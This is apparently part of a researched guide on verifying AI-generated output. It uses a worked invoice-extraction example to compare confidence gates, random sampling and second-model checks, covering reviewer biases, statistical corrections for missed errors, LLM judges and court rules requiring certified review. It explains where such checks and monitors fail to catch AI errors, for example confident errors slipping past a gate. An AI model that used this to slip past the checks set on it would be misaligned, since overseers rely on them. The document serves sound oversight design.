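Trainees who saw misleading advice first did worse than those with no AI. They copied both parts of the advice 47% of the time, compared with 26% for those who made their own judgment first. When the advice was correct, the order made no significant difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out that judging first made trainees do modestly worse. Teaching decisions are more open to interpretation than invoice dates, so the effect may differ in size for invoice checks.

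A displayed rating can influence a reviewer's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An organisation that uses a confidence gate therefore has good reason to hide the score from its reviewers, who need only the record and its source.

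### The low-prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Vision researchers established this low-prevalence effect with search tasks in the 2000s, and it worries radiologists and airport security managers because what they look for is rarely there.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven people raised the miss rate further, because a majority vote amplifies the more common answer, which for cancerous cells was the wrong one.

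The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous, but the mix of known-answer images, on which people got immediate feedback, varied. When 20% of those were cancerous too, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the known-answer images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. That is preferable if missing an error is much worse than having to take a second look.

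Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also helped. The researchers averaged nine people's estimates and rescaled them with the Platt scaling formula. In the group with 20% cancerous feedback, this cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

Neither experiment involved language-model output. The invoice company's 5% error rate is low enough to expect some effect. But reviewers who compare each field with the scan follow a routine, so they may be less likely to stop early than people judging an image at a glance.

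### Fatigue

*Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a rising probability of critical errors the longer someone works at a task. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s in people monitoring displays. There is less direct evidence on people checking AI output over a full working day.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people work on three Python tasks, either without AI or with one of three interfaces to the same model. The AI reduced workload and made the work faster and more correct. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task. A measure of checking effort, based on signs such as failed runs, pauses and rewritten code, explained part of the rise. Most of the experiment took place in a single session, so it can't show what happens after weeks of reviewing.

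Attention can also fade quickly when everything looks fine. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is at most a hint. Over a longer period, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found a steady trend in approval rates for AI code reviews, which it interprets as a sign of habituation. It found no matching decline in the language of the reviews.

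### How each design changes the job

The way a company selects records determines how often its reviewers see an error and what they know before they start. These are the invoice company's figures from earlier examples, with a second model that redoes the extraction:

| Design | Records sent to reviewers | Wrong records among them | What the reviewer is likely to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gate | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | The score was low |
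| Random sample | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | Nothing about this record |
| Second-model check | 625 | 340 (54%) | Which field is in dispute |

People who review records that fall below a confidence threshold find errors often enough to stay alert. But if the AI was unsure because the scan is blurred or the rule is unclear, the record will be hard for a person too. Reviewers who know that every record in the queue is doubtful may also start changing records that were right.

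Reviewers of a random sample see about 19 correct records for every wrong one. The low-prevalence effect and fading attention should do the most harm in these conditions, which is a problem because the company uses the sample to measure its error rate.

A second-model check flags possible errors for the reviewer, which saves time if it points to the right field. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested such a check on 800 consecutive hospital reports, 14.6% of which contained errors. Only 56.5% of the model's flags were right, but reviewing reports with its help was still faster than proofreading them unaided. However, the reviewer may resolve the flagged field and ignore the rest, or anchor on the second model's answer. To reduce anchoring, the company could show the two candidate dates in random order without identifying which model produced which.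 Too many false flags can also cause a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less and less to alarms.

### Correcting for missed errors

Suppose a share *p* of records is wrong, and reviewers flag a share *d* of the wrong records and a share *f* of the correct ones. The error rate they report will be, on average:

reported rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the true rate is 5% and reviewers catch 80% of errors with no false alarms, they will report 4%. In a sample of 1,000, they find 40 of the 50 errors. Solving for *p* gives the correction:

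true rate = (reported rate − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, flag no correct records and report an error rate of 4%, the true rate is 4%/0.8, or 5%. If they also wrongly flagged 1% of correct records, they would report 4.95%. This is close to the true rate, but in a sample of 1,000 records they would have missed 10 errors and wrongly flagged about 10 correct records. If they wrongly flagged 2% of correct records, they would report 5.9%.

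Missed errors also make a clean sample weaker evidence of a low error rate. As calculated earlier, 299 checks that find no errors support the claim that fewer than 1% of records are wrong, but this assumes reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, the company needs 373 clean checks to support the same claim.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of *d*. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 test errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. A reported rate of 4% then corresponds to a true rate between 4.4% and 5.8%, before allowing for chance in the sample itself. The correction also does not fix the 10 wrong records that reviewers checked and passed.

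### Planted errors and blind double review

To measure the detection rate, the company can plant errors. It takes records it has already confirmed, changes a value in some, and mixes them all into the queue without telling reviewers which they are. The share of altered records that reviewers catch estimates *d*, and the share of unaltered ones they flag estimates *f*. Someone has to keep a list of the planted records so that none reaches the accounts.

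Airports already use a system called Threat Image Projection, which plants fake weapons in X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners afterwards that the image was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Mixing in planted targets, with feedback after each, raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. But in another experiment, when every planted target was of one type, people got no better at finding the other.

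A detection rate measured while errors are being planted may therefore be too high for weeks when they aren't. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Suppose half of a company's errors are confused digits and half are misapplied rules, and its reviewers catch them at the rates Beck and colleagues found, 82% and 31%. If the true error rate is 5%, the reviewers will report 2.8%. If the company had planted only confused digits, it would assume reviewers catch 82% of all errors, divide 2.8% by 0.82 and get 3.4%, which is still far too low. Past errors are better to plant than invented ones, although they include only errors that somebody noticed.

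Blind double review can estimate how many errors reviewers miss without anyone having to invent errors for them to find. Two people check the same records without seeing each other's verdicts. If each finds 40 errors and 32 of them are found by both, each has caught 80% of the errors the other found. The estimated total is 40 × 40/32, or 50, including two that neither found. A third person has to settle disagreements.

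This estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, but people don't, for the same reason that models don't. In the same mixture of 25 easy and 25 hard errors, each reviewer would find about 28, with 19 in common, because both would tend to find the easy ones. The estimated total would be 42 instead of the actual 50. Planted errors don't have this problem because the company knows how many there are. A company could double-review a small part of its random sample and use planted errors of known difficulty to measure how far off the estimate is.

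### What checking costs

The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh, who argues that checking has no obvious end point, adds in the Kansas Press Association article that finding an error starts another round of correcting and rechecking. She also says that checking is hard on motivation, because writing produces visible progress, while an hour of checking may reveal only that nothing was wrong. She concludes that employers who hold workers accountable for AI output must also give them the time, training and authority to check it.

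An organisation can partly supply the missing end point. For an invoice, it can list the fields to compare with the scan, and the reviewer is finished after checking them all. A research report has no such list, because the reviewer also has to consider what the report left out.

Good checking takes time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. Extra time doesn't help someone who doesn't know what to look for. In Beck and colleagues' data, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

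Checking also takes attention. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that using AI to help understand code increased programmers' workload at every level of experience. They still had to understand the code, and they also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own understanding. Fan and colleagues found lower workload with AI, perhaps because their participants were writing code and the AI saved them some of that work.

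People do less when a task takes more effort. When Beck and colleagues required reviewers to type in the right value for any figure they rejected, reviewers rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points. If missed errors are the main concern, the company could let reviewers flag a record with one click and have someone else correct it.

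### What helps reviewers

Despite these weaknesses, human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. Errors were very common in the speech-recognition notes, and many would have been visible as odd wording. Omissions are harder to spot, according to the review.

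Automation bias isn't inevitable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a classifier could not tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's content, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored it.

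Feedback seems to help reviewers. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the gain.

Yan's results favour having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer. For an invoice, a reviewer could type the date from the scan, and a program could then compare it with the AI's record. This takes only seconds per field, but doing the same for a long report would mean rewriting it. Reviewers who judge first can also anchor on their own answer. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians who made a diagnosis before using an AI tool tended to stick to that diagnosis.

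Giving reviewers something concrete to test also helps. In *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), programmers reported less mental effort when an assistant offered tests along with its code. Linking each extracted date to its place on the scan should help similarly by taking the reviewer straight to the evidence, but none of these experiments measured how many more errors people catch with such links. An AI's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

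Warnings from other models can also help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

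Reviewers may catch fewer errors when they can consult a chatbot freely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) compared how well novices found defects in software requirements with and without ChatGPT. They found fewer defects with ChatGPT and were not significantly faster.

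## The three designs compared and combined

Imperfect reviewers weaken all three designs, so we first compare the designs assuming perfect reviewers, then relax that assumption. As before, the invoice company has 10,000 records a week, 500 of them wrong, and time for 1,000 reviews. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 records with the lowest confidence scores are wrong, with the errors spread evenly among them. Suppose also that a second model flags half of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones.

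The second model then flags 725 records, of which 250 are wrong and 475 are false alarms. That leaves time for 275 more reviews, which the company can use for a random sample of the 9,275 unflagged records. About 2.7% of those are wrong, so the sample should turn up about seven more errors.

| Design | Errors caught | Errors left | What the company learns about its error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 1,000 | 50 | 450 | 5.0%, give or take 1.3 points |
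| Confidence gate, lowest 1,000 scores | 300 | 200 | At least 3% |
| Second model, 725 flags and a sample of 275 | 257 | 243 | 5.0%, give or take about 1.7 points |

The gate catches the most errors, but it misses 200, and the company doesn't know whether that number is 20 or 2,000. With second-model review, the company catches 43 fewer errors than with the gate but gets an estimate of its error rate almost as precise as the one from 1,000 random checks. The estimate is rough because it depends on about seven errors in the small sample.

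The gate leads because it uses every review to catch errors. If the company held back 275 reviews for a random sample here too, reviewers would read only the 725 lowest-scoring records and catch about 226 errors in all, fewer than with the second model.

### When the order changes

The table below changes one assumption at a time. When there are more flags than reviewers can read, they read a random selection of the flags. When they have reviews left over, they read a random sample of the remaining records.

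| Change | Random sample | Gate | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 300 | 257 |
| Only 8% of the lowest-scoring 1,000 are wrong | 50 | 80 | 257 |
| Second model flags 68% of errors and 3% of correct records | 50 | 300 | 346 |
| Second model flags 10% of correct records | 50 | 300 | 208 |
| Time for only 200 reviews | 10 | 60 | 69 |
| Time for 3,000 reviews | 150 | 344 | 311 |
| A new invoice layout adds 200 errors that score high and that both models make | 70 | 300 | 264 |

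A change in the second model's detection rate or false-alarm rate can easily reverse its ranking against the gate. With false alarms at 5%, the second model needs to flag about 59% of the errors to match the gate. The 68% in the third row comes from Chejarla's results on school mathematics problems, so a second model could plausibly do that well. False alarms matter just as much, because once the second model flags more than about 8% of correct records, its flags alone exceed 1,000 and reviewers start leaving real errors unread.

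With only 200 reviews, the second model does slightly better than the gate because 34% of its flags are real errors, compared with 30% of the records in the gate's queue. The gate would do better if its score ranked the 1,000 lowest-scoring records well.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes such a comparison on real data. It ranked answers by a classifier that reads a model's internal state and, separately, by a judge model's own probability of "yes", then flagged the same number of answers with each method. When each method flagged 5% of the answers, the classifier found more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset. At 10%, it still found more in all six, but the difference was statistically clear in only four. These results favor scores based on internal states, which users of closed models can't get.

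A random sample never catches the most errors in the table, but it shows the effect of the new layout most clearly. Its reviewers find 70 errors instead of 50, a rise that is unlikely to be chance. Reviewers of the gate's queue find 300 errors, as they did the week before, and have no reason to suspect that 200 more have gone into the accounts. With the second model, the small sample of unflagged records should contain about 14 errors instead of seven, so the company might notice.

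Every figure falls if reviewers miss some errors. If they miss a fifth of the errors under every design, the designs' ranking stays the same. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the random sample would probably be affected most. If reviewers caught 90% of the errors in the gate's queue and 70% of those in a random sample, they would find 270 and 35 respectively, and the company would estimate its error rate at 3.5% instead of 5%.

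### What each design needs

Catching errors is only one basis for choosing. The next table describes each design used alone, without a random sample to supplement it.

| | Random sample | Confidence gate | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught with 1,000 reviews | About 50 | About 300 | About 250 |
| Is the error rate known? | Yes, within a margin of error | Only below the threshold | Only among flagged records |
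| Blind spot | Rare errors | Confident errors | Errors both models make |
| Data needed at the start | A definition of an error | A score, and several hundred or more graded records | None to run it, but graded records to learn what it misses |
| Running cost besides reviewers' time | None | From almost nothing to 20 extra answers per record | At least one model call per record |
| Response to changed inputs | The measured rate moves, slowly if the sample is small | Scores can stop meaning what they did, with no warning | The number of flags can rise or fall for several reasons |

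The main reason to combine the designs is that they have different blind spots. Random spot-checks can catch errors made with high confidence and errors that both models share, but they take more reviewer time per error found. Confidence thresholds and second-model review use reviewers' time more efficiently, but they can't be used to estimate how many errors they miss.

### Random checks above the threshold

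A confidence gate can be worse than no ranking at all at catching confident errors. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this with three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. The models got 30% to 40% of the answers wrong. Wang called an answer confident if eight further attempts at the question all gave the same number, and found that 5% to 19% of all answers were confident and wrong.

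The table shows the share of errors that a person would see after reviewing the 20% of answers ranked most doubtful. One ranking used the model's judgement of whether its answer was true, and the other used a classifier on the model's internal state. A person reviewing a random 20% of the answers would see about 20% of each kind of error.

| Model | All errors, own judgement | Confident errors, own judgement | All errors, internal state | Confident errors, internal state |
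|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 23% | 45% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 7% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 22% | 44% | 33% |

With Llama's own judgement as the score, reviewers would see 7% of its confident errors, about a third as many as a random sample would show them. The classifier did better with every model. But a classifier trained on FinQA did much worse on another set of financial questions, often worse than scores that need no training. A company therefore can't assume that a score will keep working well when the company's documents change.

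For this reason, Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people review some high-confidence answers. The results help detect changes and provide new graded examples for retraining the score.

The invoice company could send reviewers the 900 lowest-scoring records and a random 100 of the other 9,100. This would catch about 273 errors a week instead of 300. The company would learn little from one week's 100 random checks, since only two or three of those records would be wrong. But over ten weeks it would have 1,000 checks above the threshold, enough to estimate the previously unknown error rate there at about 2.5%, give or take one point.

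### Using confidence to divide the sample

The company can also get a more precise estimate from a random sample by using bands of confidence scores as its strata. The scores only have to separate records with different error rates, so they don't need to be calibrated. If they fail to separate them, the estimate is still valid but no more precise than one from a plain random sample.

Choi and colleagues used such bands in the simulated audits of GPT-5.5 described earlier, which drew on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model rated each answer's probability of being correct from 1 to 100. The researchers sorted the answers into five bands by these ratings and merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbor. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points when they checked an equal number of answers from each band and 2.46 points when they divided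 the checks in proportion to band size. The best possible division, which they calculated using the correct answers, had a typical error of 2.41 points.

Proportional division was almost as good as the ideal division, which is unusable in practice because it requires already knowing how accuracy varies within each band. A plain random sample would need about 250 checks to match proportional division, so using the confidence scores reduced the number of checks by roughly a fifth. Models were often badly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, one model's average confidence was almost 60 points above its accuracy. Sorting answers by an overconfident score can still help as long as answers with higher scores are more often correct.

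In theory, a company can improve on proportional division by checking more records in bands where the results vary most. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, show why this is risky. They simulated audits of a quarter of the items in collections where people had already judged every item, including 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. An automatic score predicted both whether each answer was supported by its source and how uncertain that prediction was.

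When they divided the checks among ten bands by predicted uncertainty, the mean squared error ranged from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher than with proportional division. In the worst case, the answers in the top band had scores close to 1, so their predicted uncertainty was low and the rule cut their checks from 25 to five. But people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, so the rule, like a gate, had moved checks away from the confident errors.

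Dividing the sample proportionally among score bands consistently improved on sampling without bands. It reduced the squared error by 7% to 38% in the eight comparisons based on people's preferences, and by about two-thirds for one question-answering system. The gain disappeared when Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores, so it came from the information in them. With ten bands, using the scores again to adjust the estimate could reduce the error by only another 1% to 5%, even with the best fixed linear adjustment.

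Using too many bands can make the estimate worse. In one test that spread 100 checks over 40 bands, 30 of the bands got only two checks each, and using half as many bands per group gave a better estimate. For the invoice company, five or ten bands with proportional checks would be a sensible start.

### Correcting a second model's error count

The share of records that a second model flags can differ from the error rate. In the base case, the model flags 7.25% of the records, although 5% are wrong. If the company knows how often the second model is mistaken, it can calculate the true error rate from the share flagged.

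The formula that corrects for a human reviewer's mistakes works here too. It is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If the second model flags a share *q* of all records, a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, the true error rate *p* is:

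*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

With *q* = 0.0725, *d* = 0.50 and *f* = 0.05, it gives 0.0225/0.45, or 5%, as it should.

But the company has to estimate *d* and *f* from records that people have graded, and a small error in *f* changes the calculated error rate a lot. Estimating *f* at 4% instead of 5% would give an error rate of 7.1%, and estimating it at 6% would give 2.8%. When the error rate is low, most flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two larger, uncertain numbers.

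*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that allows for this. If the company grades 1,000 random records, finds 50 wrong, and uses those grades to estimate *d* and *f* and correct the flag rate for all 10,000, the margin is about 3.5 points. Counting the errors in the same 1,000 records, without using the second model, would give a margin of 1.3 points.

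Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses more of the information in the graded records. It takes the share of all records that the second model flagged and subtracts the gap between the flag rate and the true error rate in the graded sample. If the second model flagged 7.25% of all records and 8.0% of the graded sample, and 5.2% of that sample was wrong, the gap is 2.8 points and the estimate for the whole batch is 7.25% − 2.8%, or about 4.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. For the invoice company, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 1.7 points, which is half the Rogan–Gladen margin but still no better than counting the errors directly.

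Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the graded records come from a period with a different error rate, provided that *d* and *f* are the same in both periods. Prediction-powered inference does not remain valid in that case. The company could therefore measure *d* and *f* carefully once and use them to correct the flag rate in weeks when nobody has time to grade a sample.

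That proviso can easily fail. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The difference *d* − *f* was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. On these questions, using one set of measured rates for both models could give a confident result that the less accurate model was better. If the invoice company changes the model that extracts its records, it should measure *d* and *f* again.

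The correction can also produce meaningless rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the checker's two rates was estimated from three graded examples for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used more examples, 164 graded pairs, to measure how well a model recognised similar points in different reviews. But the model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction turned any raw rate below 3.2% into zero.

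The formula doesn't help when a check never flags anything, because with *q* at zero the corrected rate is zero or less whatever the values of *d* and *f*. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. The automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 defects in them.

### When a judge saves human work

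The invoice company's second model catches errors well but measures them badly. Choi and colleagues tested how common this is. They compared two uses of human grading, either to count errors directly in a plain random sample or to measure a judge model's *d* and *f* so that the judge could estimate the error rate. In the symbols used here, the number of labels needed for direct counting, divided by the number needed for the judge, is:

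label ratio = *p*(1 − *p*)(*d* − *f*)²/[*p*√(*d*(1 − *d*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

The judge reduces the number of labels needed if the ratio is above 1. The formula overstates the judge's benefit because it assumes unlimited free AI judgements and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers in the graded set. In practice, people would have to grade extra answers to find enough wrong ones.

Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged. Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro (413,562 judgements), and none did on MMMU-Pro (55,971 judgements).

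A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would save human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but the ratio was 0.25, so using this judge would take four times as many human labels as counting errors directly. GPT-5.5 was 89% accurate when it judged Llama-3.1-8B, and that pair had the best ratio, 1.45. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of wrong ones.

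The cost of running the judge reduces the advantage further. For the judge to be cheaper overall, a human label had to cost more than about $0.09 for the best of the six pairs and more than $21.55 for the worst. An accountant's check might cost more than $21.55, but a quick comparison of a date with a scan would not.

These results come from multiple-choice questions with known answers, and the simulation assumed that human graders make no mistakes. Better judges could change the count. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would save labels on one benchmark of chatbot replies, although the strongest came close. On another benchmark, they found that an older OpenAI model would already save labels.

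Low error rates make it especially hard for a judge to save labels. At a 5% error rate, the formula implies that a judge equally reliable on right and wrong records must be about 96% reliable on both. The invoice company's second model has a ratio of 0.18, and even the better model, which flags 68% of errors and 3% of correct records, reaches only 0.58.

So the company should use the second model to find errors and people to measure the error rate. The base case already does this. Reviewers read every flag, so nobody has to estimate how many flags are false, and the sample of unflagged records shows how many errors the second model missed.

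### Combining scores and flags

The company can use a confidence score and a second model together. Suppose that the second model's chance of flagging a record depends only on whether the record is wrong, and not on its confidence score. The 10,000 records then fall into four groups:

| Confidence score | Second model | Records | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flagged | 185 | 150 | 81% |
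| High | Flagged | 540 | 100 | 19% |
| Low | Not flagged | 815 | 150 | 18% |
| High | Not flagged | 8,460 | 100 | 1.2% |

The combination is most useful when reviewers can check only a few records. If they can check 200, starting with the low-scoring flagged records would catch about 153 errors, compared with 69 using the second model alone and 60 using the gate alone.

With 1,000 reviews, the combination catches about 300 errors, no more than the gate by itself. Once reviewers have read the 185 records with both warning signs, the next two groups are about equally likely to be wrong, so it hardly matters to the total which they read. It does matter to the blind spots. The company could divide its reviews as follows:

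- all 725 flagged records
- the 175 lowest-scoring records that the second model didn't flag
- a random 100 of everything else

This catches about 285 errors a week, about 15 fewer than the gate alone, but it also checks for confident errors and gives the company a running estimate of what both checks miss.

Real models probably fit the assumption less well. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models were most likely to repeat another judge's errors when that judge was most confident, so the flagged high-scoring group would contain fewer than 100 real errors. Combining signals doesn't always help, either. Wang split the review budget between answers that looked uncertain from the model's output and answers that the internal-state classifier rated more likely to be wrong. This caught at most 2.4 percentage points more errors than the classifier alone, and the difference was usually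 too small to distinguish from chance. However, both signals came from the same model, and a second model may add new information.

The company can find out by recording how many reviews in each group find an error, and can then move reviews towards the groups where more do. Some errors also cost more than others, so the chance of an error shouldn't set the order of reviews by itself, as Park and colleagues argue. A flagged construction invoice with a 10% chance of being wrong may deserve a review before an office-supplies invoice with a 50% chance.

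A combined rule has more settings to adjust, so it has more ways to look good by luck. Chatrath and colleagues require a rule to be settled before anyone tests it on cases not used to choose it. They also require that if the rule fails and its designers adjust it, they test the new version on a fresh set of cases.

### Which design suits which conditions

The choice of design depends first on volume. An organisation with 300 outputs a month can often have people check all of them, or at least all the important ones. It would struggle to use a confidence threshold, because setting one with a statistical guarantee took 1,000 graded records in the invoice example. If it can't check everything, a second model is easier to start with because it can flag outputs without any graded records. At 10,000 outputs a week, a threshold soon saves more work than it took to grade the records.

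The choice of design also depends on whether the model is open or closed. An organisation that runs an open model and has graded outputs can train a classifier on the model's internal state, which gave the best scores in most of the tests described here. With a closed model, it may have only the model's stated confidence. If those scores bunch at a few values, a gate can't separate outputs finely, and a second model is the better way to find errors. The scores may still be good enough to divide a random sample into bands.

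Stakes and reversibility determine how much error the organisation can accept before it uses the output. Alves and Vermeersch contrast a wrong entry in a patient record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabelled support ticket, which is easy to catch or undo. A gate for patient records needs a high accuracy target and will send many more cases to people. For support tickets, a low target or no gate is enough, with a random sample to show when errors become more common.

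If a single error could do serious and permanent damage, checking a sample is not enough. Programs and a second model should check every output, and people should review every case where the possible loss is large, whatever its confidence score. At the invoice company, a person would approve every large payment to a new bank account, even if both models agreed on the number.

A system needs more random checks when its inputs change often. A company with the same 50 suppliers every year could reasonably use 5% or 10% of its reviews for a random sample. A company that takes on new suppliers every week should use more, and should sample the new suppliers' invoices separately until it knows their error rate.

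An organisation that has no scores, thresholds or graded records yet should start with a plain random sample. The sample catches few errors, but once reviewers have graded it, the records will show how common errors are, whether a confidence score ranks them well enough for a gate, and which ones a second model catches and misses.

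## Making verification a required step

The invoice company's combined design catches about 285 errors a week, but only if people do the reviews. In a YouGov survey for the software company Figma, 27% of Australian professionals and 28% of senior decision-makers said their organisation shares AI-generated work without checking it first. Valuing human judgement evidently isn't enough to ensure that work gets checked, since about nine in ten of both groups called it essential to customer trust, according to Dynamic Business' *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers*.

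A required step is a check that must be done before work moves on. The person doing the work can still choose to skip the check if only a rule requires it, but not if the process prevents work from continuing without it.

### Four strengths of requirement

The weakest requirement is an instruction, such as "check every flagged invoice before payment". The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is an instruction backed by penalties. It requires parties to ensure that a person responsible for a document has verified anything in it that AI produced or modified. An instruction shows only that the organisation told people what to do, and it becomes a formality once they notice that nobody asks whether they followed it. Even people who sell checking tools can fail to check. Hobbs and Hinson write that an AI-drafted message from their own business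 credited a lawyer with an appellate decision that the lawyer had written about but never litigated. Nobody checked the message before it went out, and their software flagged it later.

A signed statement goes further because it names someone who claims to have checked. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, one judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to certify that a person reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that the cited cases exist. If the statement is false, a court or employer has something definite to punish. But the signature only proves who accepted responsibility, not that the signer read anything. Once the statement is part of a template, people sign it along with the rest of the page. Under Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, filing a document counts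 as certifying its accuracy, so a filer could certify it without thinking about it.

A technical block stops work from being released until the software has a record of a check. An auditor can then see that the record existed before release, which account made it and when. Any further evidence depends on what the record contains, and a ticked box alone doesn't show that anyone did the check.

The strongest requirement is a block that only a second person can lift. It stops the person who produced the work, or who most wants it released, from approving it alone. But it proves only that two accounts took part. The second person may have assumed that the first had checked the work, and colleagues who need each other's approval every day can easily start exchanging approvals as favors.

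| Requirement | At the invoice company | What it proves | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A line in the staff manual | Staff had the rule | Nobody asks whether they followed it |
| Signed statement | "I have checked this batch" | Who took responsibility | The wording is already in the template |
| Technical block | No payment without a recorded review | A record came before the payment | Reviewers click through |
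| Two-person block | A colleague must release the payment | Two accounts took part | The colleague trusts the first reviewer |

A stronger requirement makes a check harder to skip, but it doesn't make the check better. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in the outputs they review but skip 40% of their reviews, so they catch 48% overall. If the system then blocks each output until it is reviewed, and reviewers rush the reviews they would have skipped and catch only 30% of the errors in those, the total rises to 60%. They would catch 80% if they did every review carefully.

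### Court rules on AI-assisted filings

Courts have publicly tried requiring checks, mostly as signed statements, because lawyers have filed plausible but fake court decisions generated by language models. The *FRAP and Local Rules* web page of the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which sits in Denver and covers six states, shows that the court published its 2027 rules on 20 November 2026 and that its own rule changes take effect on 1 January 2027. One of those changes, proposed in September as Rule 46.5(B)(4), makes the Tenth Circuit the first federal appeals court to require certified human review of AI-assisted filings.

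The court doesn't forbid AI. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), an article by a Russian legal news agency, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human checked the document before filing. They have to make sure that:

- every legal authority they cite exists
- quotations and citations are accurate
- the cited decisions support the arguments
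- the case record supports their factual statements
- the filing meets procedural and ethical rules and has no improper purpose, such as delay or driving up costs

The certificate therefore covers far more than invented cases.

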